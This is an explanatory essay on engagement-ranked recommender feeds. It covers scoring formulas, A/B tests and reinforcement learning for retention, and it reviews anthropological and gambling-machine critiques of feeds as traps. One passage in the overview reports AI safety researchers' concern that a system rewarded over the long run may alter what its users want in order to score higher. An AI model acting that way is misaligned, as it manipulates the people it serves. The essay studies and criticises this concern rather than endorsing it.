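# Recommender systems as traps: how feeds ranked for engagement shape what people do and want

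## How a feed ranked for engagement works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. A single service often runs several such systems. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a policy guide by academics and practitioners, lists advertisements, comment sections, suggested accounts, notifications and the choice of the next video among their uses.

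The best-known use of recommender systems is the social media feed. Most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as watch time, clicks, likes, comments and shares, which companies treat as a measure of success. The simpler alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without any prediction.

Anthropologists, psychologists, economists and AI safety researchers have each argued that feeds ranked for engagement capture the people who use them, though they mean different things by "capture". Sceptics reply that people mostly watch what they choose to. Both sides are describing the same kind of system, which is simpler than its reputation suggests.

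### From the pool to the screen

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the process of building a feed into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then picks out candidates that the user might plausibly care about, and because it can be choosing from billions of items, this step has to be quick and rough. A model that uses more computation then gives each candidate a numeric score, and the scores set the order. Finally, the platform adjusts that order for other reasons, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source. A less varied feed may keep people more engaged today but less engaged over a year, so this adjustment can also serve engagement.

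X (formerly Twitter) offers an unusually detailed example because it published the production code and numerical settings of its default "For You" feed in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes how the system builds the feed. A component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, with Phoenix narrowing millions of possible posts to a small sample. A neural network then predicts how the user would respond to each post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the same code, the system scores a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. The other 15 replace any posts that later safety checks remove.

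The network predicts how someone will react to a post they haven't seen, based on how similar users reacted to similar posts. This is why *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, calls such systems actuarial. An insurer prices a new driver's policy in much the same way, using the records of similar drivers.

Then the user scrolls, and the service logs what happens. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop at Pinterest, where engineers train a model on logged interactions, put a system built on it into service, log how people respond, and train further on the new logs. The logs therefore contain people's responses to what the system showed them, and little about how they would have responded to items it didn't show.

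### The score

The ranking stage usually comes down to one formula:

**score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability or amount)**

The model predicts the probability of actions such as a like. For quantities such as seconds watched, it predicts an expected amount. The company chooses the weight for each action based on how much it wants that action.

A hypothetical service gives each video 10 points per like, 20 per comment and 0.1 per second watched. It must choose between two videos for one viewer.

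| | Likes | Comments | Seconds watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Video B | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 | 5.1 |

Video B ranks above video A, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and half as likely to comment on it. B wins because of the weight given to each second of attention, and nobody had to decide that it was the better video. If that weight were cut from 0.1 to 0.02, A would win by 1.8 to 1.5.

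TikTok's formula had the same shape. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". The company's engineers in Beijing had written it for nontechnical staff, and a spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic, as Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* recounts. The document gave this equation:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

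The Times did not define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives the natural reading: P and E are a model's predictions for a given user, and V is the value TikTok places on each action. A passage of the document quoted by Gizmodo Australia calls the equation "highly simplified", so it is good evidence for the form of the calculation in 2021 but poor evidence for its details, especially today's.

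X's code includes the numbers that the TikTok document lacked, and they change from month to month. Mick, an outside user who read the early December 2026 release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that several had changed since August.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
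| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. People quickly missed this distinction in August, when they divided 234 by 0.5 and spread the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The report weight is so large because reports are rare. Antipov relays X's explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with the August weights the report term subtracts on average less than half of what the like term adds.

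Time works the other way round. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds a weight of only 0.004 for each second a user is expected to spend on a post, so it would take 125 seconds to match a like that was certain to happen. Likes are never certain, though. If a viewer had a 2% chance of liking a post, the like term would contribute 0.01 points, and two and a half seconds of looking would contribute as much. (The blogger cautions that scaling inside the model may alter such exchange rates.)

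X then adjusts the total. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third post keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Finally, X moves near-duplicates apart.

In January 2026, X released an earlier version of the code without the weights. Researchers told Engadget that it was of little use for understanding the platform (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release addressed much of that complaint, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, a concern readers raised in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

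### What people tell a service, and what they do

The predictions rest on two kinds of evidence. Explicit signals are those people give on purpose, such as ratings, likes, search queries and survey answers. Implicit signals are those a service infers from behaviour. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) lists how long someone watches a video, what they click and what they ignore. Implicit signals are far more plentiful. For example, a person who watches forty videos in an evening may like two and rate none, but the service can still record forty watch times.

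They are also harder to interpret. Someone may play a video to the end because it is good, because it is appalling, or because they have stopped paying attention. Moehring and colleagues argue that a long comment, a purchase or a completed survey indicates what a user wants more clearly than scrolling, clicking or even liking, though a like is an explicit signal. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests that X may give likes so little weight because a like takes only one tap, which is less effort than sharing a post.

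The two kinds of signal can conflict. In a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike those posts. Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but the working group objects that ranking helps produce it, because creators make more of whatever ranks well. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported on a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly counts outrage as interest.

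Engineers know about the gap between engagement and value. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes engagement signals as indicators of value that will not fully match any particular value in every case, and notes that companies also use many other signals. X's feed, for example, can show a survey in its twelfth slot. Outsiders rarely learn how much weight survey answers get relative to watch time.

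### How a company decides that a change is an improvement

Companies settle most questions about ranking with randomised experiments called A/B tests. They randomly assign users to two groups, change the feed for one group, and compare the results. Because chance alone decides who gets the change, a difference between large groups is very probably an effect of the change.

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, ran a typical experiment from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that engineers changed the ranking to favour images that people were likely to save and return to, and that clicks from such return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Differences of about 1% are common in this work, and it takes millions of users to distinguish them from noise.

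An A/B test needs a measure of success, which need not appear in the scoring formula. *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021) reports that TikTok's 2021 document gave the company's "ultimate goal" as more daily active users, to be reached through retention (whether users keep coming back) and time spent. If a company scores videos only on likes and comments, but keeps each change to the weights only if it raises time spent, then after a few hundred tests its feed will be tuned for time spent. The published weights therefore don't fully show what a feed is tuned for, and Moehring and colleagues want platforms to also disclose the measures by which they judge their product teams.

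A short test can also miss long-term effects, since a change may raise clicks for two weeks but wear people out over a year. To catch this, the same group recommends that companies exempt some users, called a holdout group, from design changes for twelve months or more.

### The next action and the long run

The formula so far scores each item only by the predicted response to that item and picks the one with the highest score, which engineers call a greedy approach. Ben Ayed and colleagues say that greedy ranking gives good short-term results but can make a feed narrow and repetitive, because it doesn't account for how an item affects the rest of the visit.

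Their remedy is reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over a whole sequence. The system starts from a state, here a numerical summary of the user's interests plus the most recent items and the user's responses to them. It shows an item, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that includes the latest response. It then learns to maximise the expected value of

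r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In *RecoMind* each reward is again a weighted sum of predicted responses, so the familiar score survives as one term in a longer sum.

Suppose that, of the two invented videos, B (5.1 points) usually ends the visit, while A (3.4 points) usually leads the viewer to two more videos worth 3 points each. With γ at 0.9, A is now worth 3.4 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.53 points, and B is still worth 5.1. The greedy system shows B, but the long-run system shows A because it also counts A's effect on what the viewer does afterwards.

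Experimenting on real users could spoil their visits, so the Pinterest engineers trained the system against a simulator built from their existing prediction model. They then ran an A/B test on a video platform. The number of videos people watched for longer than ten seconds rose by 15.81%, and visits of at least ten interactions became 4.71% deeper.

That experiment optimised a single visit, and getting people to come back the next week is harder. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou in late 2024, in which a fifth of users received a feed that reinforcement learning had tuned to their long-run relationship with each creator. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. One change to a mature feed usually has little effect on what people do, and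 the paper calls even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant for a service of that size. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), another Pinterest paper, combines several signals on the grounds that no single one captures a user's long-term value.

Older recommenders mostly predicted the rating a person would give a film. The shift from predicting ratings to retaining users is a large part of why people now call recommenders traps.

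### Ranking and interface

Infinite scroll and autoplay are part of the interface, though people often blame them on "the algorithm". Infinite scroll loads more items as the user nears the end of the page, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Neither one ranks items, so a chronological feed can have infinite scroll and an engagement-ranked feed can do without it. *Recommended Selves* cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's caution against thinking of social media platforms as powered by recommendation algorithms alone.

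The recommender and the interface work together. With autoplay, the recommender picks the next video and the interface starts it. The time it plays may be logged as watch time even though the viewer never asked for the video, and the recommender may use that time in later predictions. The distinction still matters for evidence, because an experiment that replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one but keeps infinite scroll tests the ranking and provides little evidence about the effect of the scroll.

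### Five views of the same machine

Anthropologists have compared recommender systems to traps, which are designed around the habits of their prey and hold it without outright force. Others compare the feed to a gambling machine, whose unpredictable rewards and lack of stopping points train people into compulsive use. Economists point out that people's preferences are divided. People do things in the moment that they would not choose on reflection, and engagement data record what they do in the moment. AI safety researchers worry that a system rewarded over the long run may change what its users want, because it can score higher that way as well as by serving the wants they already have. Sceptics reply that using a feed is a free choice, that most people do it because they enjoy it, and that even a strong habit is not an addiction.

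## The anthropologists' view: the recommender as a trap

The anthropologist Nick Seaver has made the fullest case for treating recommender systems as traps. His article *Captivating algorithms* (2018; in print 2019) draws on more than a century of anthropological writing about animal traps to explain how software holds its users. He developed the argument further in *Computing Taste* (2022), a book about the people who make music recommenders.

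Between 2011 and 2016, Seaver studied the people who build recommender systems in the United States. Getting access was slow. He told the podcast Reimagining the Internet, in *Slaps Roof of Algorithm You Can Fit so Much Taste*, that company lawyers worried about what an observer might reveal. So he went to research conferences and interviewed engineers, some repeatedly over several years, until one company took him on as an intern for three months.

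One engineer he met, whom he calls Mike, was chief scientist of a personalised radio company he calls Willow. A listener typed in an artist, and Willow played an endless stream of similar music, adjusting to what the listener skipped or liked. It could also distinguish people who wanted to stay close to their first request from people who wanted to explore. But a new listener has no history for the system to use, which engineers call the cold start problem. Mike's solution for the first week was to play hits that would bring people back. "Get them addicted," he said. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked."

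Mike also said his job was to make sure the music was awesome, and he saw no conflict between the two aims. In university labs and corporate offices, Seaver heard similar talk of catching attention and capturing users. The way engineers changed their measures of success is better evidence of what a system does than a remark over lunch.

### From accuracy to retention

Engineers built the first recommenders in the mid-1990s to help people find their way through large catalogues. Ringo, a music recommender from the MIT Media Lab, suggested CDs for enthusiasts to buy. Its makers expected people to use it alongside their other ways of finding music, Seaver told Reimagining the Internet.

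Researchers judged such systems by how accurately they predicted the ratings people would give. The standard measure was root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings:

**RMSE = √(sum of (predicted − actual)² ÷ number of ratings)**

Suppose a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films, and the viewer then gives them 5, 3 and 3. The gaps are 1, 0 and 2, and their squares average 1.67. The square root of that average, the RMSE, is about 1.29 stars. A lower RMSE means more accurate predictions, but it doesn't measure whether the viewer goes on to watch anything else.

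Its high point came in 2009, when Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had cut the RMSE of its recommendations by 10%. Netflix never used the winning system. According to Seaver, Netflix engineers often said at conferences that it was unwieldy and needed too much computation. The business had also changed during the contest, from posting DVDs to streaming. People ordering a disc by post need a good forecast of whether they will like it, but when streaming they can give up after five minutes, and Netflix can record that they did. In *Book Review*, a discussion of *Computing Taste*, Sag describes how the company turned to completion rates and viewing time, and added autoplay so that the next episode would start by itself.

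Researchers had other reasons to doubt accuracy as a goal. Improvements had become hard to find, and some researchers spoke of a "magic barrier". One explanation was that people's preferences are noisy. In experiments, people often rated the same item differently on different occasions, which limits how accurately any system can predict their ratings. Surveys then found that, past a certain point, better accuracy did not make users more satisfied. At a 2014 conference in Silicon Valley, Seaver watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with RMSE, a standard measure of prediction error, crossed out.

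Engineers turned instead to the implicit signals in streaming services' logs, such as skipped songs and abandoned films. The makers of GroupLens, a 1994 recommender for online discussion groups, had already proposed treating reading time as a sign of interest, but streaming made such data abundant. Companies could now change their software weekly or even daily and check the effect. Engineers also considered the logs more truthful than ratings, partly because people produced them without meaning to. Seaver traces that assumption to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains people by what they do rather than what they report.

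He calls the measures that followed "captivation metrics". They include the number of people who use a service in a day or a month, and "dwell time", the length of a visit. In a 2012 blog post, Netflix engineers said they now focused on "enjoyment", which they measured by how long members watched and how long members kept paying.

Much of Seaver's argument depends on companies' inference that users who stay are enjoying themselves. This inference eased a conflict between developers, who wanted to help users, and business staff, who wanted to keep them, because a single number could now represent both goals. But the research that discredited RMSE had shown only that accuracy was a poor guide to satisfaction, not that retention was a better one. A company that counts staying as satisfaction also cannot tell when it is holding dissatisfied users.

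Retention also reinforces itself, because a listener who stays leaves more traces, which the system uses to personalise what it plays next. This gives engineers a reason to get as much interaction as they can from newcomers, as Mike did with the hits.

The same shift is visible outside music. TikTok, in its 2021 document, and Kuaishou, in its experiment, both treated retention as a measure of success. Seaver's history has held up as an account of what companies measure.

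### What a hunter puts into a trap

In 1900 Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian Institution, published *Traps of the Amerinds*, a survey of Native American animal traps. As Seaver recounts, Mason defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". The animal has to take part in its own capture or death. In one of Mason's examples, a bear crouches between two logs and pulls the trigger that brings the weight down on itself. The hunter therefore has to know what each species eats, what it likes and where it is weak, and design the trap around that knowledge.

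The British anthropologist Alfred Gell took this further in *Vogel's Net* (1996). A New York gallery had displayed a tightly rolled hunting net, made by the Zande people of Central Africa, as though it were a modern sculpture, and critics disagreed over whether it was art. Gell argued that traps could qualify as art because they carry complicated ideas about hunter and prey. A trap that shoots arrows is a working model of the hunter, in which a cord senses the animal, a trigger acts as a simple brain, and a bow supplies the force. A trap is also a model of its victim. Rats like to poke about in narrow spaces, so a rat trap offers them one. Someone who had never seen a rat could work out some of its habits from the trap.

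Recommenders contain a similar model of their users. In *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*, a review of Seaver's book, Pleasants (2024) says the key insight of the chapter on traps is that designers need a picture of the different kinds of people they hope to keep. The engineers Seaver met often divided listeners into "lean-forward" people, who search and click, and "lean-back" people, who want music in the background and no surprises. Seaver told Allison Jerzak, a musicology student at Berkeley, that the engineers saw themselves as lean-forward and most of their users as lean-back.

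Gell also thought that a trap contains a scenario, a drama between hunter and victim in which a long wait ends in a sudden catastrophe that the victim brings about by its own actions. His best example comes from Ze, a singer of epics among the Fang people of West Africa, who described a chimpanzee trap to the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. A snare catches an antelope because the animal runs when it touches the snare and so tightens the knot, but a chimpanzee stops to think. Pygmy hunters therefore use a trap that relies on the chimpanzee's intelligence and curiosity. They hang a very thin thread that catches on its arm. The chimpanzee could snap the thread, but it pulls gently to see what will happen, and a bundle of poisoned arrows falls on it.

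Gell then turned to art. In his view, a successful painting stops people as they walk past. He called galleries places of capture, full of what Boyer had named "thought-traps", which hold their victims only for a time. Seaver notes that in other essays Gell grouped art with advertising as "technologies of enchantment" and wanted scholars to count both as technology in the full sense.

Daniel Miller applied Gell's ideas to the web in 2000, after fieldwork on internet use in Trinidad. Almost every day he set out to follow one line of research, was drawn in by the look of somebody's homepage, clicked through several links, and could not find his way back. That year the journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised "stickiness" as a word for a message's ability to hold attention. Seaver compares stickiness to birdlime, a glue that hunters smear on branches to catch whatever lands there. The websites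 held Miller by keeping him moving. Willow's recommender also kept its listeners moving, and it tailored the bait to each of them.

### Captivation and captology

Seaver uses an old word, captivation, for capture that works on mind and body together. The word can describe both a person absorbed in a painting and a bird held in a cage. He argues that most persuasive technology lies somewhere between persuading people and forcing them, so people who argue over which of the two it does will miss how it works.

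The dispute matters because designers have used it in their own defence. In 1998 B. J. Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford to study what he called captology, from "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg defined persuasion as a noncoercive attempt to change what people think or do. By that definition, any change a persuasive product produces is voluntary. Seaver calls this an ethical shield because it lets designers say that Facebook, whatever else it can do to its users, cannot coerce them.

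The chimpanzee example shows what is wrong with this defence. The chimpanzee pulled the thread out of curiosity, and no one forced it to. It was still in a trap, because someone who understood its curiosity had arranged what would follow. Fogg's definition would class the pull as voluntary, because its only test is whether force was present.

Fogg came to prefer the term "behavior design" because "captology" sounded too much like "capture". Seaver keeps "captology" and widens it to cover any design that treats people as bundles of habits to be captured. Fogg's former students include a co-founder of Instagram and Nir Eyal, author of *Hooked*, a guide to building habit-forming products. Mike wasn't quoting Eyal when he spoke of hooking people, which Seaver takes as a sign of how ordinary the idea had become in the industry.

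### A trap in slow motion

By the time of Seaver's article, recommendations had spread from a corner of the screen to nearly all of it. Netflix personalised its rows of titles, the order within each row and the artwork. Seaver told Reimagining the Internet that engineers had not designed earlier systems, even those from about 2010, to be the funnel for all content, and that "everything changes" when recommenders take on that role.

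To describe this, Seaver uses the idea of landscape traps from *The anthropology of traps* (Corsín Jiménez and Nahum-Claudel, 2019), the introduction to the journal issue that carried his article. Hunters in the Kalahari plant bushes that steer animals towards their snares. Ancient hunters in northern Argentina left tools and traps across the desert for later hunters. An animal in such a place is partly caught before it reaches a trap. Seaver concludes that "an infrastructure is a trap in slow motion".

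Seaver connects this to two French philosophers. Gilles Deleuze argued that modern societies rely less on closed institutions such as the prison and the factory and more on continuously adjusting what people can do as they move about, which he called control. Michel Foucault used "governmentality" for ways of governing that shape the conditions in which people choose, so that they largely steer themselves. Neither requires locking people in. Seaver calls such enclosure "no less sinister" for being incomplete, but he adds that it also hosts people. A streaming service, for example, gives its listeners a great deal to hear while limiting what they are likely to hear.

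In *Spider web anthropologies*, Alberto Corsín Jiménez makes the same point about traps in general, writing that they "are predatory but they are also productive". One of his examples is a type of hut that entomologists in Tanzania use to study malaria. They build it to resemble a village house, so that mosquitoes behave as they would around sleeping people, and fit it with devices that catch the mosquitoes. The hut also produces knowledge about how the disease spreads.

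*Computing Taste* settles on a gentler comparison, with herding. In a passage that Pleasants quotes, Seaver likens the makers of recommenders to reindeer pastoralists, who want to keep their animals around and "grow their numbers". Herding fits better than trapping in one respect, because a company gains nothing from a dead or departed listener. But it lacks the sudden catastrophe that Mason's bear and Gell's chimpanzee meet, which was part of what made the comparison with traps striking. Like a trapper, the designer of a feed still studies its users' habits, uses their own movements to hold them, and knows far more than they do.

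### No outside to escape to

Critics of the technology industry often describe users as people whose freedom has been stolen. Tristan Harris, a former Google product manager who had trained at Fogg's lab, co-founded a group called Time Well Spent to "reclaim our minds from being hijacked by technology". Seaver objects that such critics blame the companies' incentives but accept the designers' picture of people as creatures of habit whom experts can steer. Fogg and Eyal have themselves offered their expertise to people who want to resist persuasive design. The designers' picture implies that the remedy is better steering by people like Harris, which would repeat the designers' mistake if the picture is wrong.

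Seaver also denies that people could return to a state without traps. He argues that what seems like freedom is usually a set of arrangements people have stopped noticing. He gave Reimagining the Internet an example from music. Fifty years ago, taste in music largely meant choosing among the records in a shop, and a century before that there were no records. Technology shaped taste each time. He said a recommender's influence on taste may turn out to be bad, but the mere fact that it influences taste would not make it so.

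He therefore ends his article by asking how people might "recapture" traps and turn them to new purposes. He offers no plan there, but in the podcast he described an arrangement that would fit. The designers of GroupLens imagined that independent organisations, which they called Better Bit Bureaus, would hold people's recommendation profiles, so that the company supplying the content would not also own the record of each person's taste. He thought Last.fm came closest to this. It was a website that logged what its members played on other services and let them explore the collections of people with similar taste.

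It is hard to know which traps need changing. *Captivating Algorithms*, a talk on the same theme (Seaver, 2015), called attention to the need for an "ethics of captivation". The later article explains why asking whether people are free or forced is the wrong test, but it does not offer another. If every infrastructure is a trap, then a public library is one, and so is an app that keeps a child awake until three in the morning. Treating the two differently requires a standard from somewhere else.

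### Prey that knows about the trap

Gell observed that hunters design traps to escape notice. According to a glossary entry from the University of Copenhagen, a working trap disappears into its surroundings, so that a snare looks like a path. An animal that recognises the snare walks round it. Many people who use feeds know that a company is trying to keep them there, but they open the app anyway and often enjoy it, so it seems odd to call them prey.

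Gell's essay suggests that a thought-trap can work even on people who know about it. Visitors know that they are entering a gallery, and they go there to be captivated. Seaver similarly argues that people want recommenders to enchant them, which is why it is so hard to separate satisfying them from capturing them.

Rey Chow and Julian Rohrhuber, two theorists whom he cites, question whether the hunter stays in charge. Once the trap has caught something, they write, the hunter can "no longer monopolize the terms of the interaction". Sauri (2015) explains their reasoning in *Captivation and the Work of Art*, a review of Chow's book *Entanglements*. A trap is unfinished until it catches something, and what the captive then feels and does was never fully part of the design. Chow asks whose captivation counts, and wants critics to start from the experience of the captivated.

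Seaver told Jerzak a story about a listener doing something no designer had planned. Seaver's family was having dinner at a steakhouse that was playing a strange mix of crooners and other music. His sister guessed that it was a station the radio service Pandora had generated from the name Frank Sinatra. They checked at the bar, and she was right. By listening to the songs, she had worked out how the software chose them, much as Gell thought one could work out what a rat is like by looking at a rat trap.

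These replies show that a person can know about a trap, enjoy it and still be in it. But they stretch the word "captive" to cover both someone absorbed in a painting for ten minutes and someone who has tried for months to stop scrolling at night. Those two people differ in whether they can leave when they want to, which the theory of captivation doesn't measure. Chow's advice to begin with the captive also points to a gap in Seaver's evidence, since he did his fieldwork with the people who set the traps.

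### Who the hunter is

In Mason's survey, the hunter designs the trap, sets it and eats what it catches. A company divides these roles. Engineers build the recommender, managers choose its targets, and investors profit when user numbers rise. Startups display those numbers on office screens, which Seaver compares to heart monitors in a hospital room. He concludes that traps "are caught up by others" even as they catch their prey. Corsín Jiménez describes a similar predicament in modern knowledge, in which predators do not know that they are prey.

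The engineers' descriptions of their work fit this picture. Some called themselves gardeners or park rangers, and Seaver told Jerzak he did not see this as an excuse. They knew they made arbitrary choices and could change the system, but its behaviour also kept surprising them. In the epilogue of *Computing Taste*, the founder of the company where Seaver worked looks back on the power it had gained over taste and is unsure whether that was a good idea.

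To check a change, an engineer would typically type in a favourite artist and listen to what came out. Seaver told Reimagining the Internet that he estimated this happened about a hundred times for every test with a user in 2014. The engineers' own taste therefore strongly influenced what counted as a good recommendation. They were mostly white American men in their thirties, according to CASTAC's *Platypod, Episode Six*. This limits the comparison with Mason's hunter, who had carefully studied an animal unlike himself.

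Huang (2024), in *Nick Seaver, Computing Taste*, accepts the book's portrait of developers who both care for users and try to capture them, but objects that it groups together people with very different jobs. A chief executive may see things differently from an engineer or a product manager. The criticism is serious because treating everyone in a company as the hunter makes it hard to hold anyone to account. Investors may press a company to report rising retention, but somebody in the company still decides whether to send notifications at midnight. Gell's essay connects the trap to its maker more firmly than Seaver's does. The maker of the arrow trap is far away when it fires, but Gell still reads in it "the mind of its author and the fate of its victim".

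### What would count against it

Seaver's claim about metrics is the easiest to test. It would be wrong if companies regularly rejected changes that raised retention because users said in surveys that they liked the service less. But outsiders seldom learn what companies do when survey results and retention figures conflict.

It is less certain how widely the fieldwork applies. Seaver told CASTAC that his findings concern music developers, mostly in the United States, and cannot be assumed to hold everywhere. Huang asks for comparisons with other kinds of recommender. Short video looks like a stronger case of a trap in some ways, because Willow's listeners began by naming an artist and often left the music on in the background, whereas a short-video feed can start without a request and logs a reaction every few seconds. These differences are a reason to expect captological design in short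 video, but interviews with music engineers that ended in 2016 are not evidence of how TikTok's engineers think.

The landscape trap is testable too, because it depends on how much of what people see or hear reaches them through the recommender. Seaver doubts the popular idea of the filter bubble, in which a system shows people more and more of the same. He told Jerzak that people could get stuck that way only if everything came to them through one system. The less listening begins with a search or a friend's suggestion, the better Seaver's description of an enclosure fits.

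Seaver's broadest claim, that infrastructures in general are traps, is different because it is hard to think of anything that could count against it. A user's sense of freedom can't, since Seaver holds that people who feel free have merely stopped noticing what encloses them. It is better to treat the claim as a perspective and judge it by what it helps people notice. He seems content with that. He told Jerzak that he aimed to describe these systems rather than judge them, and he admitted to CASTAC that he worried about his book "coming across as being very nice".

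Most people who call a feed a trap are concerned with whether it keeps them there against their wishes. Retention figures can't show this, because a listener who is glad to stay and one who keeps meaning to cancel can produce identical logs.

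## The gambling-machine view: feeds that train compulsion

Unlike Seaver, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied both the designers of a technology and its users. During fifteen years of research on gambling in Las Vegas, she got to know compulsive gamblers and the people who designed their machines. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) is about slot machines and video poker, but critics of social media have borrowed heavily from it.

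One of the gamblers was Patsy, whose story Schüll tells in the essay *Gambled Away*. Patsy moved to Las Vegas in the 1980s and found video poker machines at the entrance to the grocery store. Her husband would give her money for food and milk, and she would lose it in twenty minutes. "I'd just zone into the screen and disappear," she said. Ten years later she was playing before work, at lunchtime, on her breaks and after work.

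Schüll calls this state the "machine zone", a kind of trance in which worries, other people and even the player's own body fade away. Gamblers in the zone play "not to win but simply to keep playing", according to De Gruyter Brill's *Addiction by Design* page, and they value a win mainly because it pays for more play. The podcast 99% Invisible links the disappearance of the slot machine's lever to the need to avoid interruptions, and reports that some players invent signals to keep cocktail waitresses away. Schüll says the industry's key measure is "time on device", which is similar to the watch time and dwell time that companies use to judge feeds.

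The zone is not always peaceful. In *I want control and I imagine I have it* (2025), Swedish gamblers describe shouting at themselves while they play and feeling torn between competing inner voices. This conflict is closer to the usual meaning of compulsion, which involves wanting to stop.

### Why unpredictable rewards keep people pressing

The usual explanation comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied animals pressing levers or pecking at discs for food. In Skinner's terms, a reinforcement is an outcome that makes a behaviour more likely, and a schedule is the rule for delivering it. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food might arrive after every tenth press. On a variable-ratio schedule, it arrives after ten presses on average, but the number varies. Animals on a fixed ratio tend to pause after each reward, while those on a variable ratio press quickly and steadily and continue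 for a long time after the food stops.

Animals on a variable schedule are slow to give up because a long dry spell is weak evidence that the machine is empty. If each press has an independent 1 in 10 chance of delivering food, twenty presses in a row will fail 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An animal that had received food on every press would have good evidence after the first failure. On a variable schedule, the next press is also just as promising as the last one, so there is never an obvious point at which to stop.

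Lotteries are unpredictable too, yet researchers rank them among the least addictive forms of gambling. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, the philosopher Manuali (2025) argues that speed makes much of the difference. A lottery player waits hours or days for a result, while a slot player gets one almost at once and can bet again. Manuali draws on Schüll's account of machines that let people bet on many lines at once, with a better than 50% chance of winning on at least one line per spin. Some of these wins were net losses. A player who bet 50 credits might get 25 back, along with the lights and sounds of a win.

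### From the lever to the swipe

A short-video feed has most of the same parts. The cue might be a notification or a dull moment in a queue. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026) describes how a full-screen video starts as soon as the person opens TikTok. If it is boring, the person swipes up for another. Videos average about 30 seconds, so someone who watches each one to the end gets about 120 outcomes an hour, and someone who skips gets more.

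Some of those outcomes are good and many aren't. Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, suggest that this mix can keep people sampling even when the average video is only modestly satisfying. A Reddit user quoted in *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), by Baughan, Zhang and colleagues, similarly described losing track of time while "scrolling through junk" in the hope of finding something interesting.

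Then the loop repeats, because the feed has no end. TikTok does sometimes tell people to stop, but the message can itself be part of the feed. *Your Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Schüll's book, describes a TikTok-sponsored video in the feed that told viewers to quit scrolling and go outside.

People who post also wait for likes and comments, which come from other users at irregular times. Writers on the subject often conflate this with the viewer's wait for a good video. The two need separate evidence, since many people scroll for hours without posting.

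### The recipe and its critic

Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) turns a similar loop into a recipe with four steps:

1. **Trigger.** At first this is something external, such as a notification. Later a feeling such as boredom or loneliness is enough.
2. **Action.** The person does something very easy in the hope of a reward, such as opening the app or scrolling.
3. **Variable reward.** What they get differs each time.
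4. **Investment.** They put something in, such as a post or a new account to follow, which makes the service more useful to them and sets up the next trigger.

A person who posts a photo gives the app a reason to notify them when a friend replies. Slot machines have little equivalent to this.

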